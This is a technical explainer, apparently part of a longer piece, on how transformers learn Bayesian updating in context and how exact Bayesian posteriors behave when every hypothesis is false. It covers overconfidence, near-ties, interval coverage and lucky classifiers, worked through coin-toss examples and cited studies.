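# How learned Bayesian updating behaves when the world lies outside the training distribution's model class

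## What is learned belief updating, and what lies outside its model class?

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising probabilities as data arrive. It starts with a set of hypotheses about where the data come from, each with a probability, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted the data. Statisticians have traditionally written down the hypotheses and done the calculation themselves, but a neural network can learn the rule from examples. Once trained to predict sequences from many different processes, the network adapts its predictions to whichever process produced its current input. Its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed, so all of the adaptation comes from the examples in the input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

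Such a network often predicts almost exactly as Bayes' rule would on data like its training data. On data from a process that the training never included, Bayes' rule itself can produce poor predictions, and a network that only approximates the rule may make different errors.

### A coin from a bag

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly without revealing which kind it is. Each kind of coin is a task, or hypothesis, meaning a process that could be generating the data. The prior is the probability of each task before the first toss, here one half. The likelihood of a task is the probability of the tosses so far under that task. Two heads in a row have probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under the 30% coin and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 under the 60% coin. Bayes'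 rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is 20% for the 30% coin and 80% for the 60% coin.

The forecast for the third toss is the average of the two coins' probabilities, weighted by the posterior: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. Each toss changes the weights and therefore the average.

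A bag can also hold coins of every possible bias, all equally likely, which corresponds to a Beta(1,1) prior. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the posterior over the possible biases is Beta(1 + *h*, 1 + *n* − *h*), and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about which coin is being tossed, and its variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the toss, which remains even for someone who knows the coin's exact bias.

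### Why training on prediction leads to Bayes' rule

Researchers draw a task from the prior, generate a sequence from that task, and train the network to predict each item from the ones before it. They don't program the prior or the rule into the network. The penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next item.

Of 10,000 training sequences from the two-coin bag, half from each sort of coin, on average 2,250 begin with two heads, 1,800 from 60% coins and 450 from 30% coins. Heads comes next in 1,080 + 135 = 1,215 of these, which is 54%. A network that forecasts anything other than 54% after two heads has a higher average penalty, so training pushes it towards the posterior predictive, even though the sequences aren't labelled with the coin that produced them.

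The general argument is short. Let *x* be the history so far and *y* the next item. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability of *y* after *x* across the whole training distribution, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the network's forecast. Adding and subtracting log *p* splits the expected loss in two:

E[−log *q*(*y*|*x*)] = E[−log *p*(*y*|*x*)] + E[KL(*p*(·|*x*) ‖ *q*(·|*x*))]

The first term does not involve the network, so training cannot reduce it. The second contains the KL divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting with *q* when the data come from *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Since every training sequence begins with the draw of a task θ, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the sum over tasks of P(θ|*x*) P(*y*|θ,*x*), which is the posterior predictive.

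The argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent *p*, the training data is unlimited and the optimiser finds the minimum. The second term imposes a further condition because it averages over histories in proportion to how often they occur in training. A bad forecast after a rare history adds little to this term, and one after a history that never occurs adds nothing, so training does not constrain what the network does after histories it never sees.

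A similar split holds for squared error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide a network's risk into its gap from the Bayes prediction and a posterior variance that no network can remove. They prove that when the training mixes several types of regression problem, uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, leaving only the difficulty of the problem itself. Their test problems come from the same mixture as the training problems.

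### How the idea reached transformers

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for networks with a memory. In one demonstration, they trained a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward, on sequences of ten tosses of coins with unknown bias. They then plotted its memory states. These formed a lattice closely resembling the one that theory predicts, in which each point stands for a count of heads and tails, so heads-then-tails leads to the same point as tails-then-heads. The network had in effect learned to keep the two numbers that Bayes' rule needs. This is amortised inference, in which the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes a single pass through the network. The theory assumed that the true process belongs to the set of hypotheses.

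Two papers from 2021 brought the idea to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They supposed that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual form of a short biography, and that predicting the document well requires inferring the concept. A prompt that lists people with their nationalities then lets the model infer the concept that the examples share. Such a prompt is unlike the training documents, since real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality ("German") to another person's name ("Mahatma Gandhi"). They proved that the inference still succeeds if each example provides more information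 about the concept than the unusual format destroys. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept is among those behind the training documents and that the prompt has a probability above zero.

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the same idea into a tool. They chose a prior, drew synthetic datasets from it and trained a transformer, which they called a prior-data fitted network (PFN), to predict held-out points. One test used Gaussian processes, priors over curves for which the Bayesian answer can be computed exactly, and the PFN's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On a harder version with no exact formula, the PFN's predictions were more accurate than those of the standard approximations, and it ran more than 200 times faster.

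### Recovering a network's prior from its own continuations

Matching forecasts do not establish that two posteriors match, because different posteriors can have the same mean and so give the same forecast. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) therefore recovers the whole distribution over tasks that a network's behaviour implies. Its method, predictive Monte Carlo, needs only the network's ability to continue a sequence. The method starts from some tosses, samples the next toss from the network's forecast, appends it, and repeats this many times. The share of heads in the completed sequence counts as one draw of the coin's bias. Many such continuations give a histogram of biases, which shows the implied prior if the starting sequence is empty and the implied posterior otherwise.

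They applied this to a two-layer transformer trained on coins of uniformly distributed bias, using 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. Starting with no tosses, the histogram closely followed the flat Beta(1,1) prior of the training data. After a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, it closely followed Beta(6,28), the exact posterior. So the network had learned the prior and updated it correctly.

Fortini and colleagues used a different method to reach the same result on another small transformer trained on coin tosses. They measured how far each toss moved the network's forecast. Under exact updating from the uniform prior, toss number *k* moves the forecast by the prediction error divided by *k* + 2, so they could infer the posterior's width from the sizes of the moves. After 200 tosses, the posterior they recovered this way closely matched the exact one. The two studies are good evidence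 that a transformer can learn Bayes' rule inside its model class, but weak evidence about how often transformers do, because the teams share an author and both used about the easiest problem available.

In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained a different transformer to predict coin flips, without giving it information about the positions of its inputs. When every flip it saw was heads, its forecast stayed the same as the number of flips grew, although the exact posterior kept changing. This happened because attention takes weighted averages, and the average of ten identical inputs is the same as the average of one.

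A weakness of predictive Monte Carlo is that it assumes the network's continuations behave, in the long run, like tosses of some fixed coin, and nobody has a practical test of that assumption for trained transformers. In the coin example, the result can be trusted because it agrees with a known answer. Aswadi and colleagues also applied the method to networks trained on different numbers of tasks, and for one unfamiliar regression prompt the recovered posterior matched neither of their two reference answers. They could not tell whether the network had departed from both answers or the method had failed.

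### Four ways for data to be unfamiliar

The model class is the set of tasks to which the prior gives weight. Misspecification means that the process generating the data is outside that set. The note *A Research Question* asks how a network that has learned implicit Bayesian inference should behave under misspecification. The answer depends on how the data differ from the training data. The two-coin bag, which Müller and colleagues used for this purpose, shows most of the possibilities.

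A task may be in the class but rare. Suppose only one coin in a thousand is a 60% coin. Exact Bayes starts with long odds against it, but the prior stays fixed while evidence accumulates, and about 36 tosses of such a coin bring the odds back to even on average. Ortega and colleagues show more generally that the total extra log loss is at most log(1/P(θ)) for a sequence of any length, where P(θ) is the prior probability of the true task. A rare task is therefore not a case of misspecification, but it is difficult for the network because rare data contribute little to its training loss. In one experiment, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on functions with a single step up or down, then showed it datasets of decreasing probability under that prior. Its predictions followed the exact posterior for the likely datasets. For the unlikely ones, it did something like copying the nearest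 data point, although the exact posterior was still defined.

A task outside the model class may also match an average of tasks inside it. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on sine waves and on sloping straight lines, but never on a sum of the two. Given points from a gently sloping sine wave, it predicted a sloping sine wave. The exact posterior predictive did the same by averaging over waves and lines, so the network's apparent invention of a new function was just averaging.

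The posterior may not settle on a suitable average even when one exists. A fair coin is not in the two-coin bag, but a weight of one third on the 30% coin and two thirds on the 60% coin gives the correct forecast of 50%. The posterior passes near those weights in the first few tosses and then moves away from them. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of the 60% coin are about 790 to 1, and the forecast has moved from near 50% to 60%. The same thing happens with curves. An equal mixture of one function that steps up and another that steps down can have a bump as its mean, but each function fits part of the data very badly, so the posterior gives both little weight and predicts something much too flat. More data do not help, because they add to the points that each function gets wrong.

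Some tasks cannot be matched by any average of the tasks in the class. Every mixture of 30% and 60% coins forecasts heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, so none can match a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The posterior moves to the 60% coin, which is the best forecast available but is still wrong by 20 percentage points. Data improve the forecast up to that limit, whereas with the fair coin they made it worse. Even the bag with coins of every bias cannot match a strictly alternating sequence of heads and tails, because any fixed mixture of coins gives the same probability to every ordering of the same tosses. Müller and colleagues also tested a case of this kind. They trained a transformer on sine waves of a single wavelength, then gave it data from a wave of another wavelength. The transformer predicted a nearly flat line, as did the exact posterior.

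The last possibility is an input outside the training distribution's support, meaning that it has zero probability in training. If a bag contains only two-headed and two-tailed coins, for example, a coin drawn from it cannot land heads and then tails. That sequence has a likelihood of zero under every task, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The posterior is undefined and there is no correct Bayesian answer for the network to approximate, but it will still produce a forecast. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, to label the input 0 as 0 and the input 1 as 1. The networks' answers for inputs in between varied widely. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs gave the gap between 0 and 1 some probability and made the answers much more predictable. The abstract of a talk at the University of Cambridge, *LLMs,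 Implicit Bayesian inference and compositional Generalization*, reports a more useful outcome, in which transformers solve harder formal-language tasks than those in their training, even where the Bayes posterior is undefined.

### Overconfidence, inconsistency and incoherence

People who say a learner fails outside its class may mean different things. One is that the learner is overconfident, meaning that it states more certainty than its rate of correct predictions or the coverage of its intervals justifies. The posterior in the fair-coin example is overconfident. It puts more than 99.8% of its weight on a coin other than the one being tossed, and its forecast gives 60% to an event that happens half the time. Its epistemic uncertainty has shrunk as it would if the model were true.

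Statistical inconsistency is a failure to converge on the truth as data accumulate. When the truth is not in the class, statisticians use a weaker standard, which is convergence on the best-fitting hypothesis, the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. For a fair coin, the best-fitting hypothesis in the example is the 60% coin, with a divergence of 0.020, compared with 0.087 for the 30% coin (using natural logarithms). The posterior in the example is therefore consistent by the weaker standard, but it is also overconfident. Exact Bayesian updating always meets this standard when the list of hypotheses is finite, the data are independent and a single hypothesis fits best. With infinitely many hypotheses, it can fail to converge even on the best-fitting one.

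A learner's beliefs are incoherent if no single prior, updated by Bayes' rule, could produce them. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) test for this using data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses or the patients in a randomised trial. By de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster whose probabilities ignore the order of such data is equivalent to a Bayesian with some prior over tasks. Its forecasts must therefore have the martingale property, which means that they don't change, on average, when the forecaster first fills in some missing observations from its own predictions. In the two-coin bag example, the forecast of heads after two heads is 0.54. A third head would raise it to 0.567 and a tail would lower it to 0.509. Weighting these by the forecaster's own 54% and 46% gives 0.54 again. If the average were different,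 the forecaster would have gained information from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

This check uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so exact Bayes passes it whether or not the coin came from the bag. Exact Bayes with a false model can therefore be overconfident or inconsistent, but never incoherent. Incoherence in a trained network shows that it has departed from Bayes' rule, whereas overconfidence may only mean that it is applying the rule to the wrong hypotheses. A transformer can depart from the rule because nothing in its architecture enforces the martingale property, which it satisfies only as closely as it has learned to in training.

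## What does exact Bayesian updating do when every hypothesis is false?

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Their posterior probabilities add up to one even if they all predict badly, so a high posterior probability means only that a hypothesis predicted better than its rivals. So even when every hypothesis is false, exact updating tends towards certainty, usually about the hypothesis that fits best.

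### Why the posterior settles on the best-fitting hypothesis

Take two hypotheses, A and B, which give an observation *x* the probabilities *p*_A(*x*) and *p*_B(*x*). After *n* independent observations, the log odds of A against B are

log odds = log(prior odds) + Σ log[*p*_A(*x*ᵢ)/*p*_B(*x*ᵢ)]

Each observation adds one term to the sum, which is positive if A gave that observation the higher probability. By the law of large numbers, the average of many such terms approaches its expected value. The true process generates the observations, so the expectation is taken under the true distribution *p*\*. Adding and subtracting log *p*\*(*x*) turns it into a difference of two KL divergences:

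E[log(*p*_A/*p*_B)] = KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*_B) − KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*_A)

If A has the smaller divergence, its log odds against B grow on average by this fixed amount per observation, so the odds grow exponentially. The prior odds stay constant, so they eventually stop mattering. This holds even if A and B are both false. The same argument applies when comparing the best-fitting hypothesis in a finite list with each of the others, so its posterior probability approaches one.

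The best-fitting hypothesis can look further from the truth than a worse-fitting one. Suppose a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the two hypotheses are 1% and 25%. The 1% hypothesis is closer to the true bias, but the 25% hypothesis fits better because its divergence is 0.072, compared with 0.144 for the 1% hypothesis. Log loss heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that happens, and heads happens ten times as often as the 1% hypothesis predicts.

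In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of one or more parameter values. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions for the posterior to converge on a single value, and found that exponential families, which include coin tosses and normal distributions, behave well under mild assumptions.

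The law of large numbers is not enough for infinite classes, because among infinitely many hypotheses there may always be some that fit the data so far by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior still concentrates near the best-fitting hypothesis under two main conditions: the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses that fit almost as well as the best one, and the class is not too complex. They also require the smallest divergence to be finite, which rules out data that are impossible under every hypothesis. In well-behaved classes with finitely many parameters, the posterior converges at a rate of 1/√*n*. For one infinite class, mixtures of normal curves, they proved a slightly slower rate of log *n*/√*n*. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear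 Models*, point out that theorems of this kind need substantially stronger conditions than theorems for classes that contain a true model, and that concentration can fail even in simple problems.

Settling on a false hypothesis does no harm if that hypothesis is right about the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that fitting a curve under the false assumption of normally distributed errors can still recover the true curve. Grünwald and van Ommen note that in linear regression with a fixed noise variance, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence also has the smallest expected squared error. Harm occurs when the best-fitting hypothesis is wrong about the quantity of interest, as in the coin examples that follow.

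### When one coin fits slightly better

Suppose again that the bag holds 30% and 60% coins but the coin being tossed is fair. Heads doubles the odds in favour of the 60% coin (0.6/0.3), which adds 0.693 to the log odds. Tails multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, which subtracts 0.560. The average gain is therefore (0.693 − 0.560)/2 = 0.067 nats per toss, where a nat is the unit of log odds and log loss under natural logarithms. This gain equals the difference between the two coins' divergences from a fair coin, 0.087 and 0.020. Over 100 tosses with 50 heads, the total gain is 6.68 nats, which gives the odds of 790 to 1 mentioned earlier.

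Before the first toss, the forecast is 45%. Its excess loss, meaning its divergence from the fair coin, is 0.005 nats per toss. After five heads and five tails, the odds are almost exactly 2 to 1 and the forecast is 49.8%, which is nearly perfect. With further balanced tosses, the excess loss rises towards 0.020 nats, four times its value before the first toss.

Individual runs vary widely around this average because the standard deviation of a single step in the log odds is 0.63 nats, more than nine times the average gain. About 14% of 100-toss runs have 44 heads or fewer, and in those runs the posterior favours the 30% coin. They raise the average excess loss after 100 tosses to about 0.024 nats, above its long-run level. After 1,000 tosses, fewer than one run in 2,000 still favours the 30% coin.

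Müller and colleagues used this bag to illustrate their claim that Bayesian models with misspecified priors become exponentially worse. The odds grow exponentially, but the loss levels off at that of the 60% coin. They also found that a model of sine waves and sloping lines could start with a good prediction for a curve outside its class and move to a wrong one as it received more points. A Gaussian process likewise became worse at modelling a step function as the number of points grew.

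### When two coins fit equally well

*A Research Question* poses a more symmetrical problem, which amounts to a bag of coins, each of which lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time. The coin being tossed is again fair. The two kinds of coin fit its tosses equally well, so the posterior never settles on either, although the note describes the posterior as contracting to a single best-fitting component.

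Heads doubles the odds in favour of the two-thirds coin and tails halves them, so after *h* heads and *t* tails the odds are 2^(*h* − *t*). The log odds follow a random walk, moving up or down by ln 2 = 0.693 with equal probability at each toss. Their typical distance from zero after *n* tosses grows in proportion to √*n*, and a lead of seven heads gives odds of 128 to 1. One coin or the other has more than 99% of the posterior in about 82% of runs after 1,000 tosses, and in about 94% after 10,000.

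A random walk of this kind also never stops returning to zero, so the posterior keeps switching between the two hypotheses. It switches about 40 times on average in 10,000 tosses and about 400 times in a million, so the spells of near-certainty grow longer. Before the first toss, the forecast is 50%, which is exactly right. During each spell, it is close to one third or two thirds, with an excess loss of 0.059 nats per toss.

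Berk's 1966 paper contains an example of this general kind, in which the posterior stays within a set of values but does not converge to any fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart also allow for ties. In their example, the data have a true mean of 0, but the model includes only normal distributions with means of at least 1 or at most −1. The means 1 and −1 fit equally well, and the theorem for such cases guarantees only that the posterior concentrates near these two values.

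Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call the coin version the fair-coin paradox. They calculate that when the hypotheses are 40% and 60% heads and the coin is fair, the posterior probability of the first hypothesis lies between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% of datasets of a million tosses. Two researchers with separate large datasets from the same coin would therefore often be almost certain of opposite conclusions.

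An exact tie is unlikely, but a near-tie behaves much the same way for a long time. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% coin with a 42% coin, which is slightly less wrong than the 60% coin, so its posterior probability must eventually approach 1. Yet in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, the 60% coin still has a posterior probability above 99%. That proportion is above 1% for every dataset length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

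Exact updating can become confident in the worse hypothesis when the hypotheses disagree strongly but are almost equally wrong. This does not happen when both err in the same direction. If the choice is between 40% and 42%, the 42% coin gains an average of 0.0074 nats per toss, the same as it gains against the 60% coin. But the 40% and 42% coins make almost the same predictions, so the random variation in the gain per toss is about nine times smaller.

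Yang and Zhu were interested in evolutionary trees, where biologists had long noticed suspiciously high posterior probabilities. The first Bayesian analysis of such trees used 739 DNA sites from five great ape species and gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Given the same data, different models of how DNA changes can give near-total support to conflicting trees. Yang and Zhu suggest that near-ties between false models are a major cause of these high probabilities. Their calculations show that near-ties could produce this pattern, but nobody knows how close to a tie the models are for real species.

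### Why updating can spoil a good forecast

In both examples an average of the two coins predicts perfectly, yet the posterior moves away from it. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, use a known property of Bayes' rule that helps to explain why. Of all the ways to distribute probability over the hypotheses, the posterior is the distribution ν that minimises

(average over ν of each hypothesis's total log loss) + KL(ν ‖ prior)

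The first term is the average of the hypotheses' losses, which can be much larger than the loss of their averaged forecast. The 30% and 60% coins together predict perfectly when their weights are one third and two thirds. With those weights, the average of the two coins' excess losses is 0.043 nats per toss, whereas putting all the weight on the 60% coin gives 0.020. The single coin is therefore better than the perfect mixture by the criterion that the posterior minimises. The first term grows with the amount of data and the second keeps the same scale, so the prior's pull towards a mixture becomes negligible. Tempering, which multiplies the first term by a number below one, delays this.

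Jacob and colleagues give an example in which the prior predicts better than any later posterior. The hypotheses are normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean, and the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Before any data arrive, uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise, so the forecast for an observation is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. If this is the true distribution, the first forecast is perfect. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the correct mean of 0, the forecast's variance falls toward 1, and the excess loss rises toward 0.153 nats per observation. The forecast gets worse because uncertainty about the mean had been compensating for noise that the hypotheses leave out.

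The prior's advantage in this example depends on the true mean happening to be close to 0. If the true mean is *m*, the prior forecast has an excess loss of *m*²/4, while the posterior forecast still ends at 0.153, so the prior predicts better only if *m* is within about 0.78 of zero. Jacob and colleagues also note that in some misspecified problems a single hypothesis predicts better than any mixture. The 80% coin from the previous section is an example, since every mixture of the 30% and 60% coins predicts it worse than the 60% coin alone. Under misspecification, a forecaster can no longer assume that the posterior predicts better than the prior, but this doesn't imply that they should stop updating. They can compare the two without knowing the truth by adding up the log losses of a forecast that updates and one that does not.

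### A guarantee that holds on any data

Exact updating keeps one strong guarantee even if every hypothesis is false. The earlier bound from Ortega and colleagues compared the forecaster with the true task, but the same bound applies to any hypothesis in the class, true or false. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) sets out this guarantee for predictors that learn from many tasks.

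The proof takes two lines. Bayesian forecasting gives a whole sequence *x* the probability ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*(θ)*p*(*x*|θ), where *w*(θ) is the prior weight of hypothesis θ. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm gives, for every θ,

−log ξ(*x*) ≤ −log *p*(*x*|θ) + log(1/*w*(θ))

The left side is the forecaster's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive items. This loss therefore exceeds the best hypothesis's loss by at most the log of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. For two equally likely coins, the excess is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for a sequence of any length. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if someone chooses the sequence to make the forecaster do badly.

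Exact updating also never has a lower total loss over a whole sequence than the hypothesis that turns out best on it, because ξ(*x*) is a weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities and cannot be higher than the highest of them. Its forecast may still be better at particular steps. The table gives the total losses for 50 heads in 100 tosses with the 30% and 60% coins.

| Forecast of heads | Total log loss (nats) | Excess over a constant 50% |
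|---|---:|---:|
| Constant 50% | 69.3 | 0 |
| Constant 45% (the prior's forecast, never updated) | 69.8 | 0.5 |
| Constant 60% | 71.4 | 2.0 |
| Exact Bayesian updating | 72.0 | 2.7 |
| Constant 30% | 78.0 | 8.7 |

As guaranteed, updating does almost as well as the 60% coin and much better than the 30% coin. But its excess loss is more than five times that of a forecaster who ignores the data and always predicts 45%. The guarantee doesn't apply to that comparison because it covers only the individual hypotheses, and a constant 45% is a mixture of them.

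The bound also shows that enlarging the class adds little loss. If the bag included a fair coin with a prior weight of one in a thousand, exact updating would lose at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats more than that coin over any sequence. When the tosses come from a fair coin, the 60% coin's excess loss reaches that amount after about 340 tosses.

A bag with coins of every bias needs a different argument, because no single coin has positive weight. With a flat prior, the probability of a particular sequence with *h* heads in *n* tosses is 1/[(*n* + 1)C(*n*, *h*)], where C(*n*, *h*) is the number of sequences with that many heads. Any one coin makes those sequences equally likely, so it gives each a probability of at most 1/C(*n*, *h*). The total loss therefore exceeds the best coin's by at most ln(*n* + 1), or 4.6 nats for 100 tosses.

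Genewein and colleagues use a larger class, in which the coin's bias can change abruptly. One of their exact methods, Partition Tree Weighting, averages over ways of cutting a sequence at its midpoint, then cutting the halves at their midpoints, and so on. A pattern with *k* cuts has a prior weight of at least 1/2^(2*k* + 1). If three such cuts are enough to separate the segments, not knowing where they fall adds at most 7 ln 2 = 4.9 nats to the total log loss, on top of the loss from learning the bias in each segment. A change away from the midpoints adds more, because isolating it takes several nested cuts. In a sequence of 256 tosses, a single change can need as many as eight, which raises the bound to 17 ln 2 = 11.8 nats.

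### When the posterior has the wrong width

The guarantee limits the total loss, but it doesn't make the stated uncertainty correct. In a class with a continuous parameter, such as the mean of a normal distribution, the width of the posterior expresses how uncertain the parameter is. If the model is true and there are many observations, the posterior is close to a normal curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). The curve's width matches the typical distance between that estimate and the true value across repeated datasets. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, therefore contains the true value in about 95% of datasets.

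Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for false models. The posterior still approaches a normal curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the estimate still approaches the best-fitting value θ\*. The width of the curve, however, may no longer match the variation of the estimate. For a single parameter and independent observations, the two variances are

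posterior variance ≈ 1/(*nV*)

variance of the estimate across datasets ≈ *J*/(*nV*²)

Here *V* is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ\*, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. *J* is the variance of the score under the true process, where the score is the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at θ\*.

Both formulas come from the shape of the log-likelihood. Near θ\*, the log-likelihood of *n* observations is close to a parabola with curvature *nV*, and exponentiating it gives a normal curve with variance 1/(*nV*). The estimate is at the top of the parabola, and its distance from θ\* is the sum of the scores divided by *nV*. The sum has variance *nJ*, so the estimate has variance *nJ*/(*nV*)² = *J*/(*nV*²). With several parameters, *V* and *J* are matrices and the variance becomes *V*⁻¹*JV*⁻¹/*n*, called the sandwich variance because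 *J* lies between two copies of *V*⁻¹. If the model is true, *J* equals *V* and the two variances are equal.

Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that the sandwich variance is the lowest an unbiased estimate of θ\* can have when the true model is unknown. With many observations, the posterior is therefore centred about as well as the data allow, even when its width is wrong.

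Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a normal model whose mean is unknown and whose variance is assumed to be 1. Here *V* is 1 and *J* is the true variance. If the true variance is 4, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, but the average of the observations varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 2/√*n*. The 95% interval extends 1.96/√*n* on each side of the average, or 0.98 of the average's standard deviation, so it contains the true mean in about 67% of datasets. With a true variance of 100, the figure is about 16%. More data does not improve coverage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

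The assumed variance also determines how often the posterior strongly supports a false conclusion. Yang and Zhu consider measurements on a fair balance, with one hypothesis that the balance reads too low and another that it reads too high. If the assumed noise variance is correct, the posterior probability of "too low" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even with very large datasets, so it is above 99% or below 1% in only 2% of datasets. If the assumed variance is one ninth of the true variance, the posterior is that extreme in about 44% of datasets.

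Ignoring dependence between observations has a similar effect. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and accidentally records every result twice. A model that treats the record as 200 independent tosses gives a posterior with half the correct variance, and its 95% interval contains the coin's bias only about 83% of the time. Bochkina gives simplified dependence as a typical source of misspecification, since people often simplify dependence to save computing time.

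The posterior can also be underconfident. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), which extends the result to models with several levels of parameters, finds that credible sets can be overconfident or underconfident depending on the true distribution. In the example with an assumed variance of 1, a true variance of 1/4 makes the interval twice as wide as it should be, so it contains the true mean in 99.99% of datasets. If the model instead learns the variance from the data, its interval for the mean has the right coverage in large datasets even if the data are not normal, as long as the observations are independent and have a finite variance.

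Exact updating is extremely underconfident when heads and tails strictly alternate. After 100 such tosses, a forecaster whose hypotheses are coins of every possible bias has a 95% interval for the bias of about 40% to 60%, even though every alternating sequence of that length contains exactly 50 heads. The forecast for the next toss stays close to 50%, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict it with certainty.

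## When does updating fail to find even the best hypothesis?

Exact updating can fail to settle on the best-fitting hypothesis if the class is infinite, none of its members is true, and a mixture of them predicts better than any single one. In a large but finite class, it may need far more data to settle on the best hypothesis than it would if one of the hypotheses were true.

### Why a true hypothesis is easier to find

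Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only rival hypothesis is that it does so 30% of the time. Heads multiplies the rival's odds by 0.5 and tails multiplies them by 1.75, so the average factor is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1. The average factor is at most 1 for any rival, because weighting *p*_rival(*x*)/*p*_true(*x*) by *p*_true(*x*) leaves *p*_rival(*x*), which sums to at most 1. The expected odds against the truth therefore never grow, however many rivals share the rest of the prior. If the true hypothesis starts with a tenth of the prior, the odds against it start at 9 to 1, and the chance that they ever reach 900 to 1 is at most 1%.

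This protection can disappear when the truth is outside the class. If the coin is fair, the 60% coin fits best, but the average factor for the 30% coin is (0.5 + 1.75)/2 = 1.125. Over 100 tosses, the expected product of these factors grows to 1.125¹⁰⁰, or about 130,000, although the product in a run with 50 heads is only about 1/790. The average is large because of a few runs with unusually many tails. With two coins, such runs become rarer as the tosses accumulate, so updating still settles on the 60% coin. An infinite class may always contain some hypothesis that such a run has just favored, which is why the concentration theorems described earlier restrict the complexity of the class.

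### An endless supply of lucky classifiers

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that the posterior can keep giving bad hypotheses more weight than good ones, however much data the learner sees. In their problem, the learner predicts a binary label from an infinite list of binary features, and each classifier uses the value of one feature as its prediction. One good classifier errs on, say, 20% of examples. Every other classifier is bad. The bad classifiers are all right on easy examples, but on hard examples each is right only half the time, independently of the others. If 60% of examples are hard, each bad classifier has an error rate of 30%.

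A classifier outputs labels, not probabilities, so Bayes' rule cannot use it directly. Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a hypothesis by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every kind of example, and they put a prior on that rate. The assumption is false here, but the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence is still the good classifier paired with an error rate of 20%. The good classifier can have any prior weight below one, but the bad classifiers' weights must fall slowly down the list, roughly as one over their position.

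The proof compares the good classifier with the luckiest bad one. After *m* examples, the good classifier has made about 0.2*m* mistakes, so its log loss is about 0.72*m* bits. (The figure 0.72 is the entropy *H*(0.2), where *H*(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ).) A bad classifier guesses all 0.6*m* hard examples correctly with probability 2^(−0.6*m*), so one of roughly the first 2^(0.6*m*) bad classifiers probably has a perfect record. Its log loss is close to zero, but its position far down the list reduces its prior weight by about 0.6*m* bits. Since 0.6*m* is less than 0.72*m*, the posterior favours the lucky classifier by odds that grow exponentially with *m*.

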